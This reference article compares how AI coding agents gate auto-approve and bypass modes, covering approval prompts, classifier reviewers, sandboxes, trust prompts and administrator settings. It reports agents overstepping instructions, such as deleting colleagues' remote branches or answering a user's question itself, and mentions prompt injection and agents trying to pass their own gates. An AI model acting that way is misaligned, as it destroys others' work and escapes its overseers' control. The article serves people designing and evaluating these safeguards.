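# Opt-in friction for auto-approve in AI agent tools

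## What agent tools ask before acting, and what it takes to stop them asking

An AI agent tool is a program in which a language model reads and edits files, runs commands and fetches web pages until it determines that a task is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples for programming. Because a command can delete data or send it to the wrong place, these tools can pause before an individual action and show an approval prompt, which the user must answer before the action runs. Auto-approve is the general name for settings that let actions run without these prompts. Vendors often put a gate in front of the stronger settings, meaning anything the user must do, or any condition that must hold, before those settings take effect. A gate may be a warning to accept, a launch option with an alarming name, a refusal to run with administrator rights, or a restriction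 that only a company's administrator can lift.

### One task in three modes

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, push the fix to the team's shared repository and "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work within a code project). The first two requests are invented, but the third comes from Anthropic's internal incident log. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an agent given that instruction listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

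In Manual mode the agent can read the project's files freely, but it asks before editing a file, running the tests, pushing, and deleting branches. The deletion prompt is useful because the developer can notice that the command targets branches on the server, where colleagues keep their work, when only the stale copies on the laptop were meant. But it is the fourth prompt in a few minutes and looks much like the other three. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* also lists a tempting answer, "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves an allow rule, a standing permission for a named command or tool.

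In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, replaces the user in deciding whether an action may run. Most actions never reach it. Edits inside the project folder run without review because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control, and a narrow allow rule for the test command still applies. Broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, are suspended while auto mode is on because they would let almost anything bypass the classifier. The remaining actions get a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking, and any that it flags get a slower check with written-out reasoning. In the design Anthropic described at launch, the classifier reads only the developer's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or file contents and web pages, where an attacker might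 have planted instructions (prompt injection).

The classifier allows the push, because Anthropic's current documentation lists pushes to the repository in use among the actions allowed by default. It blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the act is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only local branches. The agent receives the refusal and either looks for a safer way or asks. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

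This reviewer makes mistakes similar to the branch example. In Anthropic's tests at launch, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated an earlier remark by the user as consent. The sample was small and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since, so these results are better evidence of how the mode fails than of how often it fails now.

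In bypass mode, the strongest form of auto-approve, the deletion runs without a prompt. The developer finds out from the agent's closing summary or from a colleague. Any rules the developer wrote to block a command or require a prompt still apply, and the tool still prompts before the agent deletes something like the whole home directory. These checks don't protect a branch on a server unless the developer has already written a rule that covers it.

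### What a sandbox changes

A permission mode determines whether the tool asks before an action, while the sandbox, if there is one, limits what the action can reach once it runs. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces those limits. In *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Bolin (2026) describes Codex's sandbox as a set of user-controlled limits on files and network access.

Codex ties its prompts to its sandbox more closely than Claude Code does. In its Default mode, the agent works without prompts inside the sandbox and must ask to step outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in Default mode. Under Auto-review, Codex's classifier-reviewed mode,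 a separate agent approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer route, and after the other three it asked the user. Full Access, Codex's counterpart to bypass mode, removes both the prompts and the sandbox.

A sandbox protects only what the agent cannot reach from inside it. A container with no network connection would have saved the team's branches, but it would also have blocked the push in the same task. With an open connection and the developer's credentials inside, the container could have protected the laptop but not the branches. This is a large part of why people run agents without isolation. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", since each new capability needs its own configuration.

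### Two kinds of friction

Approval prompts and gates both slow the user down. A prompt takes a little attention every time it appears, and it covers a single command that the user can read on the screen. A gate appears once and covers all the commands that follow, which nobody has seen yet. Claude Code saves the answer to its bypass warning, so a developer who accepts it in January and works in bypass mode all year has spent perhaps ten seconds on it, and any benefit from the gate has to come from those ten seconds.

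Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval prompts make users less safe because some switch to Full Access, some write allow rules so broad that they cover every command beginning with the word "python", and some approve things they do not understand. A Python command can do nearly anything that the user's account can do, so a person who saves that broad rule gets most of what bypass mode offers without seeing a warning. A count of people who opted in to bypass mode will miss these users.

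The rest of this reference is about gates. Prompts come into it as the thing people are trying to get away from.

### What a gate is for

Whether a gate "works" depends on what one expects it to do. A gate can serve at least five purposes, and Claude Code's gates on bypass mode, as Anthropic documents them, include an example of each.

A gate on auto-approve can serve five purposes. It can inform users, as Claude Code's first-use warning is meant to do. It can deter them, as the word "dangerously" in the launch option's name may do without teaching them anything about the danger. It can confine the agent to a safer place. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't enter bypass mode under the root account, which has unlimited rights over the machine, unless it is running in a sandbox it recognises. A gate can also record consent. The first-use warning prompts users to accept responsibility for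 what follows, and Claude Code stores their answer in a settings file. Finally, a gate can leave the decision to an organisation, whose administrator can disable bypass mode for everyone through a managed setting that individual users cannot override.

An opt-in step can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at the others. The tool records the same consent whether or not the user read the warning. A user or an organisation can also write the stored answer into the settings directly, and then the warning never appears. The root check keeps an agent off the most powerful account, but an ordinary account on a personal laptop passes it and can still reach the owner's documents, passwords and access keys. The administrator's lock enforces the administrator's choice, but developers learn nothing from it. Deterrence can fail in a worse way, if the alarming name puts off cautious users who would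 have set up a container first but has no effect on users in a hurry.

### The change of default in 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March, describes the default at the time, when Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and shell command. Until then, the best-known way to avoid these requests was bypass mode. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July, but users still had to opt in.

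Anthropic reversed that on 7 August, announcing in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Among other reasons, it cited the finding that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, and a study it commissioned in which paid testers caught far fewer planted dangerous commands than the classifier did. The approval rate proves little by itself, since most prompts are for harmless commands that users should approve. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, though people may also reject a plan because they would like a different one. Anthropic does not claim that auto mode guarantees safety, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

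Anthropic soon extended the new default to every plan and every cloud provider for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, according to its release notes for 25 and 28 September. In late October it began to bring the default to most of its other Claude apps. According to the documentation, sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and for scripted runs with nobody at the keyboard.

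Nothing since then has reversed the change. According to oaoage's unofficial Japanese release log, *Claude Code の版ごとの変更点（日本語）*, the default was extended on 19 November to somewhat older models on cloud providers. The 4 December release, summarised in oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026), made small adjustments. Scripted runs now end with an error when auto mode cannot check an action, and some permission prompts are shorter.

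Auto mode now has almost no gates. New users start in it and see a notice the first time. Someone in Manual mode can switch to it with a few key presses and no confirmation, or by answering "Yes, and switch to auto mode" when prompted about a shell command. Claude Code's heavy gates (the launch option, the warning and the root check) now apply only to bypass mode. This probably changes who encounters them. Before August, developers who only wanted fewer interruptions had a reason to use bypass mode. They now get that by default, and the people who still choose bypass mode presumably want something more, such as an agent that no classifier can block. Evidence from before the change therefore needs some care when applied to the present.

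### Uptake, selection and the informed user

The questions to examine in the evidence are how much a gate changes uptake (the share of users or sessions in which an auto-approve mode is in use) and how the people who pass the gate differ from those who turn back.

A gate's effect on uptake and its effect on the share of users who understand bypass mode have to be measured separately. Suppose 100 people want the mode and 40 of them understand it. If a gate turns back 20 people who don't understand it, 80 users remain and half are informed. If it instead turns back 20 who do, perhaps because they know enough to worry, 80 users still remain but only a quarter are informed. A gate could also turn nobody back and teach 30 people who didn't understand the mode, which would raise the informed share to 70% without changing uptake. To distinguish teaching people from changing who gets through, researchers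 need to measure understanding both before and after the gate.

This report uses a testable definition of "informed": the user can say what auto-approve mode permits, what could go wrong, and what would limit the damage. Years of programming experience don't count, and neither does clicking "accept". An informed user may still choose to run the mode on an unprotected laptop. A determined user is willing to put up with the opt-in steps to stop the prompts, whether or not they are informed.

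Anthropic's documentation explains most of what a user should know about bypass mode in Claude Code. The mode permits nearly every edit, command and network request at once, including changes to the files that control the user's shell and the repository itself. The agent could overstep a vague request, misjudge what a command will affect, or follow instructions planted in something it reads. Any damage is confined to whatever isolated environment the user has set up, but users should also know that its extent depends on which credentials the agent can find there.

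A user might wrongly believe that a short list of allow rules limits the agent to those commands in bypass mode, where allow rules have no effect. Another might trust plan mode, in which the agent is supposed to propose changes without making them. In a terminal session with bypass available, Claude Code still instructs the agent not to make changes, but if the agent attempts an edit anyway, it goes through without a prompt.

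## Warnings, launch options and refusals to start: the gates an individual user meets

Claude Code's bypass mode has more gates than any other mode covered here, and most other vendors use only one or two of them.

### Claude Code's bypass mode, step by step

Anthropic explains that a session can enter bypass mode only if the user enabled it before starting, either with a launch option such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions` or with a default saved in the user's or the organisation's settings. A developer who loses patience with approval prompts mid-session therefore has to quit and start again. This puts a short delay between the annoyance and the decision, but saving bypass mode as the default removes that delay from later sessions.

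Files in a project folder can't enable the mode. If a downloaded repository contains a setting to enable it, Claude Code ignores the setting and starts in Manual mode.

Another launch option makes bypass mode available without turning it on. The user can then switch to it by pressing Shift+Tab, which cycles through the modes, so nearly all the friction is at launch. Bypass mode comes just before auto mode in that cycle, so a user heading for auto mode passes through it. In a session that began with bypass mode enabled, the menu for approving a plan also offers a switch to bypass mode in place of the usual "Yes, and use auto mode".

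The first interactive session with the mode enabled opens with a dialog asking the user to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. If the user declines, Claude Code exits instead of continuing in Manual or auto mode, and the user has to start it again without the launch option. Declining therefore takes slightly more work than accepting, which seems backwards for a warning. A third button, "continue in auto mode", would fix this.

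Once the user accepts, the dialog reappears only if someone deletes the saved answer from the user's settings file or starts a session that doesn't load those settings.

Scripts can't answer dialogs, and Claude Code doesn't show one in non-interactive runs. Anthropic doesn't mention requiring an earlier acceptance for these runs either. Background sessions, which continue without a terminal window, have stricter rules. Claude Code refuses to start one in bypass mode until the user has accepted the warning in an interactive session and that acceptance is on record. If the acceptance is saved only in a project's local settings, it satisfies an interactive session, but a background session ignores the bypass request and starts in Manual mode. This is probably because an untrusted repository could otherwise accept the warning on the user's behalf. Brewpirate, an unofficial copy of the settings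 reference from May 2026, gives that reason for why Claude Code ignores acceptances in a project's shared settings.

A background session needs a recorded acceptance but a scripted run on the same machine apparently doesn't, which is odd because both may run unattended. Perhaps Anthropic didn't want to break build servers, where no one has ever opened an interactive session. Scripted runs start in Manual mode by default, and Claude Code then denies any action that would need approval. The script's author has to write allow rules, supply some other means of approval, or choose a mode that doesn't require it, such as bypass mode, which takes the least thought of these options.

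Users on Linux and macOS also have to pass the root check, which is discussed separately below because it raises problems of its own.

Bypass mode still prompts the user before the most destructive deletions, including those of the working directory and top-level system folders. If the user doesn't answer within two minutes, Claude Code denies the command and the agent continues with other work. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code stops asking and denies further attempts immediately until the user sends a new message. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and doesn't replace a sandbox.

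Since version 2.1.311, users have been able to turn this last prompt off, but only by setting a separate environment variable (a named value that the shell passes to a program at launch) whose name includes the words "even more dangerously". Claude Code ignores the variable in settings files, and the variable has no effect in the desktop app, VS Code's chat panel or background sessions. Anthropic evidently didn't treat an old acceptance of bypass mode as covering the new risk. Unlike the bypass-mode gate, the newer one has no dialog and no stored acceptance, but Claude Code prints a notice each time it starts with the variable set.

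All these gates are designed for a person at the keyboard, but an agent that can run commands could try to pass them itself. In auto mode, the classifier by default blocks the agent from launching another agent that runs without approvals or a sandbox, and from sending keystrokes to Claude Code's own terminal window.

### A warning, no warning, and a box already ticked

VS Code shows more warnings than Claude Code does. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a first-use dialog for each of four settings that relax approvals. Under Assisted permissions, an AI judge assesses each action, while Allow all runs everything in the session without asking. Autopilot does the same, and also answers the agent's questions and keeps it working until it considers the task complete. The global setting extends auto-approve to every workspace, and Microsoft suggests Allow all for people who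 don't need that.

VS Code and Claude Code differ most in how they gate their classifier-reviewed modes. VS Code asks for confirmation the first time a user selects Assisted permissions, while Claude Code enters its counterpart, auto mode, without confirmation. Claude Code used to ask, or at least could. The May 2026 settings in brewpirate include one for skipping an "auto-mode opt-in prompt". By August, Anthropic was asking some users who had chosen a different default whether they wanted to switch to auto mode.

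Both designs are defensible. A classifier-reviewed mode removes the human check that Manual mode provides, so a warning is reasonable. But it also adds a check that bypass mode lacks, and a warning could scare people away from the safer of the two ways to avoid prompts. Microsoft cautions that the judge can make mistakes under Assisted permissions and that destructive actions may run unconfirmed under Allow all, but a user who remembers only that both options came with a warning won't know from that which one to prefer.

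A first-use warning can also omit behavior that matters to the user. David Ramel describes an example in *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot (Preview) for AI Prompts* (Visual Studio Magazine, March 2026). He had to enable a preview setting and then confirm an "Enable Autopilot?" dialog. He told the agent to research a software repository and, if it found several candidates, to stop and ask him which to link. The agent asked, but while he was briefly distracted, it made the choice itself and continued. Microsoft's warning covers skipped confirmations for file edits, commands and external tools, so someone who read it closely could still be surprised when the agent answers a question they wanted to answer themselves.

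In VS Code, choosing to run a session in a worktree (a second working copy of the same project) also turns on auto-approve, because these sessions always use Allow all. The worktree keeps the agent's edits away from the main copy but doesn't limit what commands can reach.

Cursor, another code editor built around AI agents, went further in mid-2026 by adding a box labelled "Enable Auto-review", already ticked, to its prompt for approving a command. Boudreaux complained in *Run mode not respected* that he had deliberately chosen a stricter mode, in which only listed commands run without approval, and that accepting one command with the box ticked changed the setting for all his work. Cursor called the box "an intentional nudge" and conceded that it wasn't clear enough on consent. It also made the fair points that Auto-review still checks risky commands and that the editor remembers if the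 user unticks the box. Still, the box is the reverse of a gate, because the user has to act to avoid auto-approve rather than to enable it.

### Launch options and their names

Codex has separate switches for approval prompts and the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a user can turn off prompts at any sandbox level, so an agent can run without ever asking and still be unable to write outside the project. The option that turns off prompts has a neutral name, `--ask-for-approval never`. The options that remove the sandbox have alarming names, `danger-full-access` and `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`. OpenAI marks the combination of no sandbox and no approvals as not recommended. Claude Code's launch option uses the word "dangerously" for skipping permissions, whether or not there is a sandbox. Codex's names are more accurate, because an agent that never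 asks is much less risky when it can't write outside the project.

The long Codex option's name is accurate and frightening, but it can't deter users who type the six-character alias, `--yolo` (for "you only live once"), instead. Docker's *YOLO Mode* describes "YOLO mode" as the community's nickname for running an agent with everything auto-approved, and lists the same short option for GitHub's Copilot CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. VS Code accepts `/yolo` as a chat command.

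Leaving an option out of the help text doesn't seem to deter people much either. Codex once had `--full-auto`, which turned off prompts inside the project sandbox. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that the command-line help never listed it, yet scripts and automated builds used it widely because it was the easiest way to make the agent just run. He gives no usage figures. OpenAI first deprecated the option with a warning, then removed it from scripted runs by the end of August 2026. Anyone whose script depended on it now has the small extra step of naming the sandbox level they want.

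Codex also stores "do not show again" answers for some on-screen notices, so a user may see a warning inside the program only once. Users have to type a launch option every time they start the program, unless they save an equivalent default.

CodeNote's *Giving AI Coding CLIs Full Permission to Run Autonomously* reports that Gemini CLI's `yolo` mode can't be saved as a default, so the user has to name it at every launch. CodeNote takes the purpose to be preventing accidental full-permission sessions, and the rule looks well suited to that, since someone who used the mode yesterday won't find it still on today. But the rule is less strict than it sounds, because Docker lists a keyboard shortcut that switches the mode on mid-session. Gemini CLI refuses the mode in a folder the user hasn't marked as trusted, according to Inventive HQ, an IT guidance site.

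### Modes chosen from a menu

The ChatGPT desktop app can work on local files and run commands, and using its Full access mode takes two steps. According to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), the user must first switch the mode on under Settings > General, which only adds it to the permissions menu. Existing chats don't change until the user selects it there. Auto-review needs the same preliminary step. The text beside the Full access switch warns that the app can edit any file and use the network without approval, and that this "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior". Under this report's definition of an informed user, the text covers what the mode permits and what could go wrong, but leaves what would limit the damage to a linked page. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* (July 2026) found the same three levels in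 the settings and compared the new control to giving ChatGPT power of attorney over the computer.

When ChatGPT connects to other services, a user can choose "Allow all actions" for an eligible app or account. OpenAI leaves this option out of the standard selectors that apply across a whole account or workspace, so nobody can approve everything there with one choice.

Cursor's equivalent of bypass mode is Run Everything, a setting with no sandbox and no classifier. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends it if "You accept the risk and want zero prompts", and does not describe any dialog. Separate protections for file deletion, files outside the project and browser use can still force a prompt.

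Cline, an open-source coding agent, has even less friction. The user turns on its version of auto-approve by ticking a box, with "no confirmation dialogs, no additional warnings", according to Cline's *YOLO Mode*. Cline built the mode mainly for a scriptable command-line tool, where a dialog would make little sense, but the box is also in the graphical settings.

The scope of an opt-in can matter more than how hard it is to make. CoCo, an agent from the data company Snowflake, offers Bypass Approvals in the chat window's mode menu. Selecting it changes every chat in every project on the machine until the user switches back, according to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, whereas VS Code's Allow all covers one session. A CoCo user who turns on Bypass Approvals for one quick task and forgets to switch back has opted in for all later work. A few tools prompt regardless of mode. Snowflake advises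 against using Bypass Approvals for overnight runs because it considers a stalled task safer than a runaway agent.

Claude in Chrome, a consumer agent that operates the user's web browser, relies more on fixed limits than on a gate. The user picks "Skip all approvals" from a menu, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* mentions no confirmation dialog. The guide warns that nothing checks the agent's actions automatically in this mode. But it also lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, such as granting authorisations or entering sensitive information into a website, and others that are prohibited altogether, including purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions. The mode therefore allows less than its name suggests. Fixed limits are probably better for a general audience, since they work even if the user hasn't read a warning.

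The table compares these gates. The Gemini CLI row is based on CodeNote, Docker and Inventive HQ, and the other rows are based on the vendors' own documents.

| Mode and gate | What triggers it | Does it recur? | Where acceptance is stored | Unattended runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code bypass mode: enabling | Wanting the mode in a session | At each launch, unless saved as a default | No acceptance; a saved default sits in user or managed settings | The gate applies |
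| Claude Code bypass mode: dialog | First interactive session with the mode enabled | No | User's settings file | Scripted runs show no dialog; background sessions need acceptance on record |
| Claude Code bypass mode: root check | Starting as root on Linux or macOS outside a recognised sandbox | At each launch | Nothing to accept | The gate applies |
| Claude Code bypass mode: most destructive deletions | Wanting them to run without a prompt | At each launch, through a variable | Nowhere; settings files don't count | Scripted runs can use the variable; background sessions can't |
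| Claude Code auto mode | No gate, only a notice the first time | No | Nothing to accept | Scripted runs start in Manual mode unless told otherwise |
| VS Code: Assisted permissions, Allow all, Autopilot, global setting | First selection | No | Microsoft's guide gives no location | Microsoft describes the dialogs for use in the editor |
| Codex full access, command line | A launch option or equivalent setting | At each launch, unless saved as a default | A saved default sits in the user's configuration file | The same options apply |
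| ChatGPT desktop app, Full access | A switch in the settings, then a menu choice | The switch stays on | App settings | OpenAI describes the switch for the desktop app |
| Cursor, Run Everything | A choice in the settings | No | The setting itself | Cloud Agents never ask |
| Gemini CLI, `yolo` mode | A launch option or shortcut; refusal in untrusted folders | At each launch | The user can't save it as a default | The launch option is necessary each time |
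| Claude in Chrome, Skip all approvals | A menu choice | No dialog described | No separate acceptance described | Some actions still need explicit permission |

### Checks on where the tool is running

These vendors advise ordinary users, with varying firmness, to work inside a container before turning off prompts on a local machine, but none describes a rule requiring it. Anthropic tells users to run bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers or virtual machines. Microsoft gives similar advice for the setting that skips all permission checks when Claude runs as an agent inside VS Code. For its own Allow all option, Microsoft asks users to trust the workspace and offers an optional sandbox for terminal commands, which stays in force even when no prompts appear. Google's *Core concepts* also describes sandboxing in Gemini CLI as optional.

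Codex's environment check is gentler because it only recommends a setting, and the user can choose another. At launch, Codex checks whether the folder is under version control. If it is, Codex recommends letting the agent edit files in the workspace. If not, it recommends read-only access. This tests whether the user could undo the agent's edits, which may matter more than isolation for everyday work.

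OpenAI marks full access in Codex as not recommended for general use, but makes an exception for some containers. Codex's own Linux sandbox may not work in Docker, because the container can block the operating-system features it needs. In that case, OpenAI tells users to configure the container as the boundary and run Codex with full access inside it. A count of how often people use full access will therefore include some of the most careful users as well as some of the least careful.

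Isolation is built into agents that vendors host themselves. Cursor runs each of its Cloud Agents on a dedicated machine, without approval prompts. Codex's cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages. The user meets no gate because the agent never runs on the user's own machine.

Docker Sandboxes brings this arrangement to the developer's own computer. The user starts an agent with a short command, and Docker runs Claude Code inside the sandbox with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` already added. It also starts Cursor in its no-prompt mode. The sandbox doesn't pick up the user's personal Claude Code settings, so an acceptance saved on the laptop doesn't carry over. The user no longer has to type the launch option, but does have to install and use the sandbox. That seems a much better hurdle, because using the sandbox isolates the agent and accepting a warning doesn't.

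Isolation has limits that no gate described here tests for. Anthropic documents a dev container, a container set up for programming work, that shares the project folder with the host machine, so a bad edit inside it appears outside immediately. A malicious project can also send out anything the agent can reach in the container, including Claude Code's own login credentials. OpenAI gives the same warning about Codex. Both companies advise using such containers only with trusted repositories, and Anthropic also advises restricting network access and keeping the host's secret keys out. An environment check that only confirmed the presence of a container would not show whether the user had taken these precautions.

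Claude Code's root check is the only outright refusal among these environment checks, but it tests which account is running the tool rather than how well the environment is protected. An ordinary account on an unprotected laptop passes, while the check blocks a developer who runs everything as root in a disposable container with one project and no secrets, unless Claude Code recognises the container as a sandbox.

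In *Autonomous mode and a git push I almost missed*, a developer explains that Docker containers typically run as root. The check had stopped him from using bypass mode in a container he had built for that purpose. He thought the check reasonable in general but misplaced there, since the container was isolated and disposable. Some container images start as root even though they include a non-root user, according to Microsoft's *Add a non-root user to a container*, so a developer can end up as root without choosing to. In June 2025 a user named Mete hit the same refusal while trying to run Claude Code in a development container on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers on servers. These individual reports don't show how many people the check obstructs, but both users were already working in a container, as Anthropic recommends.

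The check is still useful inside a container. On Linux, files in a shared folder keep the same owner and permissions inside the container as outside, so an agent running as root can generally change files there that an ordinary account couldn't. An agent without root rights is also less able to alter the container's own defences, such as a firewall. Anthropic's solution is a non-root account, which its example container already uses, but users who built their own container have to change the account themselves. They meet the refusal just when they are trying to do the safer thing. Some will make the change, but others may go back to running the agent on their laptop, where they pass the check.

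### What a saved acceptance can prove

Claude Code records acceptance of its warning dialog as a single true-or-false value in a settings file. Usually the value is true because someone using that account saw the warning and accepted it. But a user or an organisation can also set it directly, and a developer who copies the settings file to a new computer copies the acceptance too. The value doesn't include who accepted, when, or what the warning said at the time.

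Where a person did accept the warning, the record doesn't show what they planned to use bypass mode for. An acceptance given before a weekend experiment still applies to work on a production system six months later. A better record would include the date and the version of the warning, so that Claude Code could show the warning again when bypass mode changed significantly. This would still be weak evidence of understanding, but it would show what the user had agreed to.

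Other vendors tell users they are responsible but don't require them to accept that responsibility. In December 2025, LiamX (2025) asked on Cursor's forum how to avoid clicking "Accept" so often. The reply directed him to the setting and added that anyone who allows Run Everything accepts responsibility if the AI acts wrongly. Someone who finds the setting without asking may never see that reply, or the line in Cursor's guide about accepting the risk.

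The vendors' guides don't settle whether accepting the warning shifts legal liability. They present acceptance as a step in using the product, and cite no statute, court ruling or contract clause that would give the click a particular legal effect. Liability would depend on the terms of service, the law that governs them, and who suffered the loss. A developer may also have no authority to accept a risk for an employer, and the colleagues whose branches disappear from the shared server never saw the dialog.

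## Project trust prompts and administrator controls

A developer who accepts Claude Code's bypass warning makes a choice about their own sessions. At a trust prompt, the developer decides whether a project folder is safe enough for its settings and code to take effect. With a managed setting, an administrator has already made the decision for the developer.

### Opening a project for the first time

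A downloaded repository may include a Claude Code settings file with allow rules, plugin sources and environment variables. Anthropic says that Claude Code shows a trust dialog when a user starts an interactive session in a folder they haven't trusted before. According to Anthropic's settings guide, the project's allow rules, requests for access to other folders, plugin sources and most of its environment variables take effect only after the user accepts. Rules that block a command or require a prompt apply immediately, since they can only restrict the agent further.

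Accepting the dialog can therefore turn on auto-approve for some commands. If the project's settings allow every Python command, a user in Manual mode gets most of what bypass mode offers by agreeing to trust the folder. Claude Code asks separately about any MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) that the project lists.

Claude Code saves the answer to its trust prompt for each directory except the user's home directory, where acceptance lasts for one session and no setting can make it permanent. Anthropic's security guide doesn't mention whether subfolders inherit a saved answer.

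Codex loads a project's own configuration only after the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Depending on the setup, it may also run in read-only mode until then. Even in a trusted project, the default sandbox keeps the project's Codex configuration folder read-only, which stops the agent from rewriting its own settings there.

Gemini CLI has the most informative of these prompts, but Google's *Trusted Folders* says the feature is off by default. Once a user enables it, Gemini CLI scans each new folder and lists the custom commands, MCP servers, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points), skills and settings it finds. It also warns about dangerous settings, such as those that auto-approve certain tools or disable the sandbox. The user can then trust the folder, trust its parent folder, or decline.

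If the user declines, Gemini CLI runs in a "safe mode" that ignores the project's settings, doesn't connect to MCP servers, and asks before every tool call, even if the user has turned on auto-approve everywhere else. It also won't enter `yolo` mode in untrusted folders, but this presumably protects only people who have enabled the trust feature. Fewer individuals use the tool now. Google stopped serving it to consumer accounts on 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that companies with business licences and holders of paid API keys keep access.

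If a user declines to trust a folder, VS Code opens it in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, debugging, extensions and the project's settings, according to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*. A banner at the top of the window lets the user trust the folder later.

Gemini CLI asks only once per folder whether the user trusts it, then saves the answer. Trusting a parent folder covers everything inside it, including repositories downloaded later that no one has reviewed. Cursor works similarly. In the forum thread *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user asked for a way to skip the trust prompt in interactive sessions, and the reply suggested trusting a parent folder once to cover all the repositories in it. This is convenient when the folder holds only the user's own work, but a poor idea if they also download strangers'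 code there.

### What a trust prompt tests

Users answer a trust prompt by saying whether they trust a project, and in particular its authors. VS Code's refusal button reads "No, I don't trust the authors". This is the right question if the concern is that a stranger has planted something in the repository. It has little to do with whether the agent will behave well, because an agent can misread "clean up old branches" even in a repository whose authors are all honest and competent.

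People will say yes to their own employer's code whether or not they know anything about agents, so accepting the trust prompt is very weak evidence that someone understands auto-approve, even if they answered carefully. The prompt stops people who doubt the project, and they may be happy to use bypass mode elsewhere.

The consequences of declining also matter. Someone who opens a folder in VS Code to use an agent has to trust the folder or lose much of the agent's help. A Gemini CLI user can decline and keep working with more prompts, so a "yes" there probably reflects a real judgment somewhat more often. But that answer is based on the project as it was that day. Gemini CLI shows the trust prompt only once per folder, so the user doesn't see it again if a later update brings new settings into a trusted folder.

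### Why a project's own files should not turn on auto-approve

The people who write a repository's settings file also write the documents and code that the agent reads, but any damage affects the person who opens the repository. If a settings file could enable bypass mode, a malicious author would control both what the agent reads and whether its actions are checked. A developer with no malicious intent could also commit their own preference for bypass mode, which would turn off the prompts for every colleague who used the repository.

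This is why Claude Code ignores bypass mode when it is set in a project's files. Before version 2.1.257, the setting took effect from any file, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*. The current rule covers both the shared settings file and the personal one that Claude Code keeps inside the project folder, and it also applies to auto mode.

It doesn't cover every relaxed mode. A project's settings can still start a terminal session in the mode that accepts file edits without asking. That mode also runs a few commands that move, copy and delete files inside the project. Version control can undo most of the resulting damage.

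Settings that restrict the agent can come from any source. For example, a project can block Claude's file tools from reading outside the working folders, but it can't lift such a block if the user has set it.

Anthropic's cloud sessions, which run on a remote machine with a fresh copy of the repository, ignore bypass mode in any settings file. Anthropic says this is because a repository's checked-in settings could otherwise start a session in that mode. The session starts in whichever mode the menu shows, and the user gets no message that the setting was ignored.

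Google leaves more to the user. The warnings in Gemini CLI's trust dialog suggest that a trusted project can supply its own auto-approve settings. Anthropic's rule seems better because it protects people who click through the dialog without reading it. The drawback is that each team member who wants bypass mode has to enable it personally, even when the team has built a safe container for it.

Security researchers have found tools treating an approval step as passed when no person had made the decision. Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code's startup trust dialog and delivered the fix through automatic updates, according to the advisory text in Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536*. Gemini CLI used to trust the folder automatically when it ran with nobody at the keyboard, according to the advisory text in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*. Google changed this behavior, so if Trusted Folders is on, such a run now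 stops with an error in an untrusted folder unless whoever set it up has explicitly told Gemini CLI to trust the workspace. Google warned that the change could break some existing automated builds.

Claude Code appears to be more lenient about trust checks in scripted runs. In August 2026, Anthropic's security guide stated that these runs skipped trust verification, and the current guide describes the trust dialog only for interactive sessions. By default, scripted runs still deny any action that would need approval, which limits what an untrusted project can do.

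### Managed settings in Claude Code

Developers can't loosen a managed setting. But for a few security settings, a stricter value in a user's or project's own files still takes effect, according to Anthropic's *Managed settings*.

An administrator can ban bypass mode with a single setting. Claude Code then rejects the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` launch option. If the definition of a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) requests bypass mode, the subagent runs in the main session's mode instead. Before version 2.1.223, subagents that requested bypass mode got it despite the ban. Developers can also put the setting in their own file to keep themselves from using bypass mode when they're impatient, though they can remove it later.

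A separate setting bans auto mode. Auto mode then disappears from the modes that Shift+Tab cycles through, and a session that requests it starts in Manual mode. If the ban takes effect during a session in auto mode, Claude Code leaves the mode and shows a notice that settings have disabled it. The `/status` command shows users which managed source applies to them.

Where the settings apply depends on how an organisation delivers them. It can place them on each device, where the operating system can protect the file from changes, but according to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, settings delivered this way don't reach cloud sessions on Anthropic's machines. Settings from Anthropic's admin console do reach cloud sessions, but Claude Code doesn't fetch them for Cowork sessions that run locally in the Claude desktop app. A company that uses both products therefore needs both methods.

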